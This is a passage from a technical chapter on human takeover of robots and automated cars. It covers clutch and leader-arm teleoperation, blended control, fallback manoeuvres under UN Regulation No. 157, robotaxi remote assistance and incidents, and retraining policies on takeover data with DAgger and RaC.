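In most cars, the steering wheel turns with the road wheels even while the automation steers, so it is already in the right position when the driver takes over. A robot operator's controls often have no such link to the robot. Suppose a robot arm copies the position of a handheld controller. While the policy is in control, the arm moves but the operator's hand doesn't. If the hand is 20 centimetres from the matching position at the takeover, the arm receives a command 20 centimetres from the previous one. At 50 commands per second, the arm would have to move at 10 metres per second to get there in one step. The robot's low-level controller may cap the speed, but the arm still makes an unintended movement.

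#### A clutch with relative motion

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, a method for collecting takeovers as training data, avoid the jump with a clutch. The operator holds a virtual-reality controller and presses its side button to take over. From then on, the arm copies only how far the hand has moved since the press:

$$x(t) = x(t_0) + \big(h(t)-h(t_0)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the gripper, $h$ is the position of the hand and $t_0$ is the moment of the press. At $t_0$ the bracket is zero, so the arm stays where it is until the hand moves. The system treats rotation the same way. Similarly, a computer's pointer doesn't jump when the user lifts the mouse and puts it down elsewhere.

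Hu and colleagues also give operators a heat map, laid over the overhead camera image, of where the grippers were during the original demonstrations. It shows which positions the policy's training is likely to have covered.

An operator using a clutch may run out of room and need to reposition a hand, as a mouse user does by lifting the mouse. In RaC, releasing the button to do this also returns control to the policy. For long takeovers, a designer could add a separate button that holds the robot still while the operator moves the hand back.

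#### Leader arms that follow the policy

A leader arm is a smaller copy of the robot arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot copies its joint angles. If the leader has motors, the system can run this link backwards while the policy is in control, so that the leader follows the robot. A simple controller applies a torque to each leader joint of

$$\tau = K\,(q_{\text{robot}} - q_{\text{leader}}) - D\,\dot q_{\text{leader}},$$

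where $q$ is a joint angle, $K$ sets how strongly the motor pulls the leader toward the robot's position and $D$ damps the movement. At the takeover, the system stops pulling and the robot starts to copy the leader. The two are already aligned, apart from any lag. If the leader trails by a tenth of a second while the robot moves at 20 centimetres per second, the mismatch is two centimetres.

The operator can also feel the policy's movements by resting a hand on the leader. But the leader needs motors strong enough to move it and weak enough for a person to overpower safely. It also has to resemble the robot, unlike a handheld controller, which can work with many kinds of arm.

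#### Hand-in-the-Loop

Robot hands with many joints make the mismatch harder to solve. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, copying the operator's pose opens the robot's hand and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. Their robot has two arms with seven joints each and two hands with 21 each. The operator wears motion-capture gloves with a controller mounted on each, and presses a foot pedal to take over.

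The method applies the idea of relative motion to the fingertips. Let $v_i(t)$ be the vector from the wrist to the tip of finger $i$. At each step, a program looks for robot joint angles that satisfy

$$v_i^{\text{robot}}(t)-v_i^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v_i^{\text{human}}(t)-v_i^{\text{human}}(t_0)$$

as closely as possible, after adjusting for the different hand sizes. It also penalises finger collisions and sudden joint movements. Relative motion alone could leave a gap when the operator pinches something, so the program gradually shifts its target toward a closed pinch as the operator's thumb and finger come together.

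The method measures the speed of the operator's wrist, smooths it and adds the resulting small movement to the policy's command for the arms. This addition fades to zero when the wrist stops moving, so the operator can nudge the arm without first finding a neutral position.

Li and colleagues first tested the moment of transfer, using a drill and a bread clip. In each trial, control alternated between the policy and the operator, who took over three times, for a total of 30 takeovers per method and object. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. With Hand-in-the-Loop, the grip held in nearly every takeover. The average jump in the hand's joint commands was about 640 times smaller than with direct switching for the bread clip and about 100 times smaller for the drill.

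A second test covered what the operator could do after taking over. It started with the operator already in control, so jumps played no part. Two operators made five attempts each with every method:

| | Direct teleoperation | Hand-in-the-Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to pick up and place small parts | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Retries after failed grasps, all ten trials | 8 | 1 |
| Average time to pick up the drill | 15.5 s | 14.4 s |
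| Trials in which the operator worked the drill's trigger | 10 | 8 |

The advantage with small parts is substantial, but with only ten trials it could be due to chance. The one-second difference with the drill is small compared with the usual variation of about five seconds. Direct teleoperation also did better on the trigger. Li and colleagues attribute this to a finger mapping slightly different from the one operators were used to, and to the operators' lack of a sense of touch.

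The takeovers were also useful as training data. Li and colleagues started with a policy trained on 20 hours of demonstrations and added one hour of either Hand-in-the-Loop takeovers or ordinary demonstrations. Across three long tasks, the policies trained on takeovers scored 19% higher on average. Each score came from only ten runs and included credit for partly finished tasks.

### Switching fully or blending

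Hand-in-the-Loop offers a full takeover and a "copilot" mode, in which the policy keeps acting and the human adds corrections. Copilot data generally produced the best policies. Li and colleagues suggest that this data stays closer to the situations the policy reaches on its own.

The simplest form of blended control is a weighted average,

$$a = (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \beta\,a_{\text{human}},$$

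where $\beta$ is the human's share of control. A full switch changes $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in one step, while a blend can raise it gradually. Spreading a 20-centimetre mismatch over two seconds limits the unintended movement to 10 centimetres per second. But half a second into that transfer, the human still has only a quarter of the control. This may be fine for straightening a robot's wrist, but it would be dangerous for an emergency stop, which should take full effect immediately.

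Averaging the two steering commands can also be worse than following either one. If the policy steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the driver steers 10 degrees right, an equal average sends the car straight into it. The driver then sees that the car isn't following a correct command and may not know whether to steer harder or let go.

Haptic shared control makes disagreement between the driver and the automation easier to notice, because the automation acts through forces on the steering wheel that the driver can feel and overpower. *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* compared shared control with a full switch of control. In a simulator, 30 people steered around a stationary car with five or seven seconds to a collision, ten times with each method. Their own car's lateral position varied less with shared control.

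Who starts the transfer also matters. Keeping some of the automation's influence tends to help when the car asks the driver to take over. But when drivers take over on their own initiative, holding back part of their control worsens both their driving and their comfort. They may have seen something the automation missed and need to overrule its steering.

Blending also makes it harder to work out afterwards who did what, because the executed command may be one that neither the human nor the policy chose. A log should therefore store both original commands and the value of $\beta$ alongside the executed command. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a weak swerve came from a hesitant driver or from automation steering the other way.

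### Mode confusion and unintended override

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is controlling. A driver may think the car is still steering itself after the automatic steering has switched off, or may not realise that it is still on. Control can also be split between the driver and the automation. In many cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the automatic speed control but leaves the automatic steering on, so a single "on" light does not fully show what the automation is controlling.

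A driver can override the automation unintentionally, for example by bumping the steering wheel with a knee or pressing the wrong pedal. Designers can require a firmer input before the automation gives up control, but then a driver in an emergency has to push harder too. Separate displays showing whether the driver or the automation controls steering and speed, with a distinct sound whenever control of either changes, would at least reveal the mistake.

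A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, shows why an override and mode confusion need separate evidence. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was driving along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. Through traffic had to turn right at the junction where the street ended, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on.

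The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 feature. But data from the car show that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. His statement to police is therefore consistent with the recorded override.

Fortune describes the finding as a sign that the software was not to blame. The pedal data point to the driver's input as the source of the speed, but the NTSB had not determined the probable cause or established why he pressed the pedal. This would be mode confusion only if he misunderstood what the software would do, and he may instead have mistaken the pedal for the brake or pressed it for some other reason.

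The remedy depends on the explanation. A clearer display might help a driver who expects the car to slow down by itself, but it would do little for one whose foot is on the wrong pedal. For that driver, the car could limit acceleration when it detects a building straight ahead. The driver would need a way to override the limit, because a false detection could otherwise keep them from moving out of the path of a truck.

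## Reaching safety when nobody on board takes over

Some drivers won't respond even when given plenty of time, and a robotaxi has no driver to alert. In either case, the system has to reach a safe state with whatever still works. Its main options depend on very different conditions.

| Fallback | When it is reasonably safe | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The system can still steer and detect obstacles, only less well than usual | The traffic behind is much faster |
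| Stop in lane | Traffic is slow, or drivers behind have a long, clear view | On a fast road, at night, past a bend, or in rising water |
| Leave the road | Sensors cover the sides and rear, and a free shoulder is within reach | The sensors have missed a person or vehicle in the way |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The backup has working sensors and takes over early enough | One fault disables both controllers |
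| Return to an earlier state | The way back is clear and the objects are still usable | Something has spilled, broken or moved |

### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

Slowing down suits a car that can still drive but can't see as far as usual, for instance because dirt covers a camera. Suppose the car takes a time $\tau$ to start braking and then slows at a rate $b$. At speed $v$, it can stop within its detection range $R$ if

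$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le R.$$

A car that detects obstacles 200 metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay can travel at up to 137 km/h and still stop in time. If the detection range falls to 100 metres, the limit is 95 km/h, and at 50 metres it is 65 km/h.

Stopping in lane demands the least of the system, which needs only brakes and enough steering to stay between the lines, but another vehicle may hit the stopped car. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, and each driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to avoid a stationary car. The chance that someone hits it is 0.17% after one minute, 1.7% after ten and 8% after fifty. These inputs are illustrative, but because the risk grows the longer the car stays there, a designer has to plan how it will get moving again as well as how it will stop.

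In some places even a short stop is harmful. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. One passenger escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater. City leaders in Austin said Waymo cars had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026.

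Pulling over avoids most of these problems, but the car has to keep moving, possibly with damaged sensors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. According to Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the crash, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually a good response to a minor collision, but here staying put would have been far safer.

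### Handing over to a simpler controller

Lui Sha described a more general arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated controller normally runs the machine, with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly as a backup. A switch passes control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

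The braking formula gives such a set for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. If the backup starts braking after half a second and slows the car at 4 m/s², the car needs 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A switch that checks ten times a second has to add the 2.8 metres the car covers between checks. It must therefore take control from the learned policy when the obstacle is about 113 metres away, unless the car is already slowing enough.

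This design is useful because the switch doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar situations. The detectors described earlier try to estimate whether a policy is about to fail. This switch only checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety if the policy failed, so it also protects against a policy whose actions are smooth and confident but wrong.

The guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate. On packed snow, where the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², the same car needs 207 metres to stop, so a switch set for 113 metres acts much too late. The backup also has to detect the obstacle, so it offers no protection if it uses the same failed camera as the policy. For many robot tasks, nobody can write down the safe set. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, but they have no similar formula for which states of a half-folded towel are still recoverable.

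### Rewinding a robot arm

A robot arm has an option that a car on a motorway lacks, which is to go back and try again. Rewind-IL, the system that Zheng and colleagues built around their plan-inconsistency score, works in four steps:

1. Before operation, a vision-language model goes through videos of the demonstrations and marks clean intermediate states, such as the moment just after a grasp closes.
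2. For each of these checkpoints, the system stores the policy's internal encoding of the most typical example. An average of all the examples might not correspond to any state the robot can actually be in.
3. While the robot works, the system tracks which checkpoint the scene resembles most. Once the resemblance has failed to improve for 30 steps, or one second, it treats the checkpoint as passed and can use it as a place to return to.
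4. When the inconsistency score crosses its threshold, the arms move straight back to the joint positions recorded at the checkpoint. The system deletes the old plan and the policy starts afresh.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on a two-armed robot with six tasks and 20 runs per task in each condition. In half of the conditions, an operator deliberately nudged objects or reopened drawers until part of the task failed. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

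| Recovery method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Return to a checkpoint | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Return to a checkpoint, with FAIL-Detect as the alarm | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| Back up only until the alarm clears | 66.7 | 20.8 |

Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector raised the alarm. Backing up until the alarm cleared was almost useless, because the robot stopped on the same path that had led to the failure.

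The disturbed runs probably overstate how well the method works. Compared with no recovery, rewinding removed about 71% of failures in those runs but only 40% of the failures the policy produced by itself. The operator stopped interfering once the task had failed, so the second attempt was easier than the first. When the policy fails without interference, the second attempt is as hard as the first.

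Rewinding also moves only the arms, so it can't undo damage such as a broken glass. The space between the arms and the checkpoint was clear in these tests. If it isn't clear, Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the recent movements or using a motion planner. They list checking the scene before a rewind as future work. Their weakest results came from folding a towel, where the detector caught only half of the failures and rewinding raised the success rate in undisturbed trials from 60% to 65%.

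*ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that rewinds the robot before a person helps, so that the person starts from a better position. In one example, a mug misses its holder and lands on its side, which is difficult even for a human operator to fix. The rewind therefore has to start before the mug falls, and it can be pointless if the alarm comes too late.

### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

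*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the most detailed public rule on fallbacks for cars. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond to one, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a standstill.

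| Time since the request | What the rule requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal plus a sound or vibration. On-board screens stop showing films and other distractions. The car keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates, includes vibration and stays escalated |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum risk manoeuvre starts, with hazard lights |
| 13 s at the earliest, with some exceptions | The car may change lanes to reach a better stopping place |
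| After standstill | The system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't drive off by itself, and the driver must restart it before using the system again |

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car going 130 km/h that starts the manoeuvre ten seconds after the takeover request and brakes at that rate travels 524 metres between the request and standstill. At 60 km/h, it travels 201 metres. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

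If the driver falls asleep, the car may take much longer to stop. The system has to treat a driver as unavailable unless two separate signs, such as blinking and head movement, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before it sends the takeover request. With the ten-second wait and nine seconds of braking, the total can reach 64 seconds, during which a car that started at 130 km/h travels about 2.1 kilometres.

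The system therefore has to be able to drive safely the whole time. It must stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. The cruise control in the two Ford crashes could not be relied on to do this. If avoiding a collision takes braking of 5 m/s² or more, the system can brake at full power without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, though it might no longer be able to meet all the rule's usual requirements.

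The car has to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances, which may be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may exceed 60 km/h. To help the car avoid stopping in a fast lane, these lane changes may make an approaching driver brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change.

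### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 amendments left this sequence largely unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a summary from a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a supplement that restricts routine lane changes to roads where the car can assess the speed of approaching traffic. The supplement also covers the system's status after an engine restart. The summary mentions no change to the 4-second or 10-second limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) also describes a further amendment, proposed by the UK in May 2026, that would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system.

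A much broader set of rules followed in June. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185, the part that allows countries to recognise each other's approvals, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

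AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, says the new rules cover systems with and without a user on standby. If a standby user is missing or doesn't respond, the car has to reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself, but the rules don't specify where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance in which the car might stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space.

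This freedom makes sense because the best place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. But it makes reporting more important, and the draft's reporting duty had a gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 note in which SAE International points out that the duty to report a failed fallback does not cover a car that completes its stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way. Under that wording, a controlled stop in the middle lane of a motorway would count as a success.

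Negotiators amended the fallback requirements again before the June vote, so the final duty may be wider. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that the new rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on manufacturers' safety arguments and on monitoring cars in use. The width of the duty therefore matters, because regulators can't learn from unsafe stops that nobody has to report.

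### Two Teslas in live lanes

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how dangerous a stationary car can be. They drew wide attention in September 2026, after Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* and a companion article matched them to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Popa (2026) compares the two cases in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

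| | Florida, 6 October 2025 | Arizona, 31 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2020 Tesla Model 3 | 2020 Tesla Model 3 |
| Where it stood | Centre lane of Interstate 4 | Loop 202 freeway in Mesa |
| Time | About 9:25 pm | Just after 3 am |
| What hit it | A semi-trailer, which pushed it into a second one | A Ford F-350 pickup |
| Outcome | Tesla driver died | Tesla driver died |
| Visible in Tesla's filing | Driver assistance "verified engaged", speed 0 mph | The same |
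| Blacked out in Tesla's filing | Account of the crash, software version, whether the road was inside the approved operating area | The same |

Local news outlets reported the police account of the Florida crash independently of Electrek. WKMG ClickOrlando's *Fatal crash shuts down I-4 in Seminole County* (2025) reported the next day that the truck driver had tried to avoid the stationary car. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) added that it was unclear why the car had stopped. Electrek linked the crash to Tesla's filing by inference from the place, month, model and time, all of which fit closely.

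Nobody has publicly established why either car stopped. In the Florida case, Electrek suggests that the system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car still. The driver may also have stopped deliberately. The label "engaged" doesn't show why the car stopped, because the federal rule covers any crash in which driver assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car can sit still for longer than that before something hits it. Electrek says it doesn't know whether Tesla's system caused the death.

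The crashes are therefore strong evidence that standing still in a fast lane is dangerous, but only weak evidence of what Tesla's software did. Tesla's filing for the Florida crash indicates that the company has data from the car's event recorder, which could probably show whether the software braked in error or the driver pressed the pedal.

The truck driver in Florida had very little time. At the 65 mph limit, a truck that can brake at 5 m/s² needs about 128 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 4.4 seconds. By the image-growth formula used earlier, a stationary car starts to look noticeably closer about 4.5 seconds before impact, so a driver relying on that cue alone would have to recognise the danger almost immediately. Hazard lights help because drivers can see them from much further away.

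### Advice from a distance

Robotaxi companies also employ people who help the cars remotely. SAE International distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, and the distinction matters here mainly because of delay. A remote driver steers by video, so if the picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the steering command takes another 0.2 seconds to return, a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time. The same delay makes no practical difference to an assistant who tells a waiting car that the lane ahead is closed.

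Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers. According to its 2024 blog post on "fleet response", a car can send them its camera views and a question, such as whether a road is closed. They can answer or propose a path, but the software on board keeps control and can reject the proposal.

In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey, in response to his questions, that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Some of the assistants worked in the Philippines. Waymo said the typical one-way transmission delay was about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Cruise had disclosed in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

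A quarter-second delay is harmless when an assistant is giving advice. The wait for a free assistant matters more, and an average staffing ratio gives little idea of how long that wait becomes when many cars need help at once.

### When every car needs help at once

Take a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which needs help once every two hours for one minute. On average, this keeps

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1\ \text{minute}}{120\ \text{minutes}} \approx 8.3$$

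assistants busy. Requests sometimes bunch together by chance, so a company needs more than nine people. The next table uses the standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and vary in length. The last column assumes instead that all 1,000 cars send a one-minute request at the same moment.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests | Time to answer 1,000 cars at once |
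|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 18 s | 100 min |
| 12 | 18% | 3 s | 83 min |
| 20 | 0.04% | Almost none | 50 min |

If all 1,000 cars need help at once, 20 assistants take 50 minutes to answer them, and the average car waits almost 25 minutes. The same team may reasonably seem too big on an ordinary day, when hardly any car waits. Answering every car within two minutes would take 500 assistants, so hiring can't solve the problem. Reducing the number of questions works much better. If the cars could resolve 95% of them alone, 20 assistants would answer the remaining 50 in three minutes.

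A real case of this kind occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Maxwell describes Waymo's cars "freezing in place en masse". Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo gave its own account a few days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut caused a spike in these requests. This created a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

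Waymo's explanation fits the arithmetic, and reducing the number of questions is the right kind of remedy. The 7,000 successful crossings don't rule out a serious jam, because one car waiting at a junction can block everyone behind it. A fleet also needs a rule for what a car does if no answer comes, so that the remote team isn't a single point of failure. For example, after 30 seconds the car could leave the junction and wait at the kerb.

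### Closed lanes and police roadblocks

Remote advice helps only if the car detects that it needs help. In May 2026 a rider in San Francisco said that a Waymo car had driven through an active work zone on a freeway, which led to a police response. Maxwell reports that Waymo then suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places while it reviewed how its cars handle construction.

The problem came back after freeway service resumed. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, citing their behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones. Hogan describes another incident behind the ban in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California Highway Patrol officers sometimes slow traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, so that crews have a gap to clear debris or a crash. A Waymo car caught behind one of these rolling roadblocks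 tried to get past, and the officers had to hold it back.

No fallback in this section would have helped, because the car didn't treat the roadblock as a reason to stop or wait. It was presumably working well by its own measures, with a clear lane ahead and every sensor functioning. Hogan notes that even human drivers who have never seen a rolling roadblock tend to slow down and follow the police car.

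Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after the ban. On 20 November it issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Hogan, Waymo is handling the recall with a software update, so the cars stay on city streets. Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two recalls on the same day and that one still had no fix.

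Waymo replies that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its overall crash record is good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. A difference that large over that distance is a good reason not to judge the cars by a few videos.

It is also compatible with the ban. Rolling roadblocks and closed lanes make up a tiny share of all driving, so a car could handle them badly with almost no effect on the average. An injury count also excludes the delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. Waymo told CNN that problem incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it has more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers. But San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers still frequently have to help with stalled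 robotaxis, so the company's fallback partly relies on the police.

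## Retraining on the states where people took over

Every takeover produces a recording of a situation the policy couldn't handle and what a person did about it. How well retraining on these recordings works depends on what the person does after taking over, which parts of the recording go into training, and whether anyone notices the failure.

### The DAgger loop

The standard procedure is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

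1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best in a validation test.

The expert can share control in the early rounds, because a poor first policy reaches states that a better one will never visit. Ross and colleagues often got the best results when the expert took control only in the first round.

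Step 4 pools the data because a policy trained only on the latest round can overcorrect. Suppose the first policy lets a van drift to the left, so the expert's answers in that round are all to steer right. A policy trained only on those answers may steer right everywhere and end up on the right verge. In the next round, the expert's answers would then all be to steer left, and successive policies could alternate between the two errors without improving. A policy trained on both rounds has examples of how to return from either side.

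To turn this into a guarantee, let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average error of a policy $\pi$ in the states that round $i$'s policy reached. Under certain conditions, training on the pooled data ensures that after $N$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N.$$

The left side is the average error that the policies made in states they reached themselves. The first term on the right, $\epsilon_N$, is the error of the best single policy on all the pooled data. The last term, called regret, shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. By round 20 the newest batch is a twentieth of the data, so adding it hardly changes the policy. The policy therefore does almost as well on the new batch as it would after training on it.

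At least one of the $N$ policies does as well as their average, so its error in the states it visits is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. The recoverability bound, $uT\epsilon$, depends on this error rate.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The loss has to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and a neural network's loss is not strongly convex as a function of its weights. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly with the length of the task, so a 1,000-step task could need on the order of 1,000 rounds, while the robot studies in this section use between three and ten. Finally, $\epsilon_N$ is small only if some policy can fit all the expert's answers at once, which is impossible if the expert answers inconsistently. The theorem explains why the loop should help, but an engineer can't use it to predict how good the fourth policy will be.

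### Why people prefer to take control

Step 3 is easy when the expert is a program. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. A planning program supplied the answers for Super Mario Bros., and a person supplied them for the kart-racing game.

People find it hard to name the right action when they aren't controlling the machine. Drivers, for example, rely on seeing the car respond as they steer. If the policy is driving, the car doesn't respond when they turn the wheel, so they may turn it further, and the recording then contains a much larger correction than the situation needed.

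The two-armed robot that Hu and colleagues used for RaC takes 60 commands per second, each made up of 14 numbers. Nobody can write down the 3,600 correct commands for one minute of operation, but an operator who moves the robot by hand produces them without thinking about it. This is why HG-DAgger and most later work with real robots record only what people do while people are in control.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Data Inoculation* that once a skilled person has control, the robot soon leaves the states that the policy would have reached by itself. So only the first few steps after the switch directly teach the policy about its own mistakes, and the remaining steps are much like an ordinary demonstration.

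### Recover first, then correct

In RaC, Hu and colleagues tell operators what to do when they take over, and classify each segment of human control by the state it ends in. A recovery segment ends in a state that the demonstrations contain at an earlier point in the task, while a correction segment ends in a state from a later point. For example, pulling a hanger back out of a crumpled collar is recovery, and pushing it in properly is correction.

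The method starts with a round of full demonstrations and a first policy. In each later round, operators watch the policy work, take over when a failure looks imminent, and follow two rules:

- Recover, then correct. The operator brings the robot back to a familiar state and then completes the current sub-task from there.
- End the episode. As soon as the operator has finished, the run stops, even if the rest of the task remains.

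The new training data consists only of the operator's actions and any complete runs in which the policy succeeded without help. The engineers then train on all the training data collected so far and start another round.

Recovery segments undo progress, but Hu and colleagues argue that they are easier to learn than corrections. A robot can start inserting the hanger from many positions above the shirt, and it can return to any of them, but only a few positions count as having inserted it. Returning therefore takes less precision than finishing, and the policy has already been trained on many examples of how to continue from a familiar state. An operator who instead makes a correction directly from an unfamiliar state demonstrates a new skill, and the next unfamiliar state may require a different one.

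A policy that can return can also try again. Suppose each attempt at a sub-task succeeds 60% of the time, and after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a familiar state 90% of the time. Hanging a shirt has five sub-tasks, so the chances are:

| | One sub-task | All five |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 60% | 8% |
| Up to two retries | 89% | 57% |
| Unlimited retries | 94% | 72% |

With two retries, the policy finishes the task seven times as often, even though it is no better at inserting the hanger. This figure assumes that attempts are independent. If the robot misjudges the collar's position in the same way each time, it will keep missing, and retrying won't help once it has torn the shirt.

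The second rule is to stop early after a rescue, which leaves more of the operator's time for the sub-tasks where the policy is currently failing. If the run continued, the later sub-tasks would start from states that the human and the policy produced together. The policy alone may never reach those states, so data from them may not help it much.

### Five hours against 89

Hu and colleagues' policy hung a shirt successfully in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. They compare it with two earlier systems, ALOHA Unleashed and GR-3:

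| System | Training data for shirt hanging | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA Unleashed | 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours | 75% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours, plus images and text | about 64% |
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |

The 89 hours are an estimate that assumes demonstrations averaged one minute each. The policy that reached 75% had also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which at the same rate brings the total to about 144 hours. The figure for GR-3 is rougher still, because its developers reported partial progress, and Hu and colleagues worked out the share of complete successes by measuring the bars in a diagram. GR-3's robot also had to turn its base to reach the rack.

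Hu and colleagues closely copied the ALOHA Unleashed task, including the child-size polo shirts, but used a different robot, grippers and network. With 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 66% to 87%, so the result roughly matches 75% but doesn't show an improvement. The 5 hours of data also leaves out the time operators spent watching the policy and resetting the scene.

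Hu and colleagues also made a more informative comparison by training policies on full demonstrations alone, using their own robot. RaC needed at most half as much data to reach the same performance. It also did better than training on correction-only data collected in the style of HG-DAgger. A factor of at least two, on one task, is a safer estimate of what the two rules contribute than a factor of 18. The remaining difference presumably comes partly from the hardware and the network.

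Hu and colleagues removed the rules one at a time in a simulated assembly task. With both rules, operators recorded between one and two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the first rule, the ratio started at about three to one and reached ten to one in later rounds, so people mostly push the task forward without it. Removing the second rule as well made the policies improve more slowly. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery than the data recorded without the first rule. In a sample from DROID, a large public collection of robot data, only 3.7% of episodes contained any.

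RaC policies took longer than the others in successful runs, which fits with their retrying. When a part got stuck, one policy trained only on full demonstrations kept pressing hard until the part went in.

Hu and colleagues also report that success rose almost linearly with the average number of recoveries per successful run, and they compare this with language models that do better when they reason for longer. Each data point is a policy from a successive training round. Later policies had more data and were probably better at everything, so the trend doesn't establish that more recoveries caused the rise in success.

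### Operator burden in mobile manipulation

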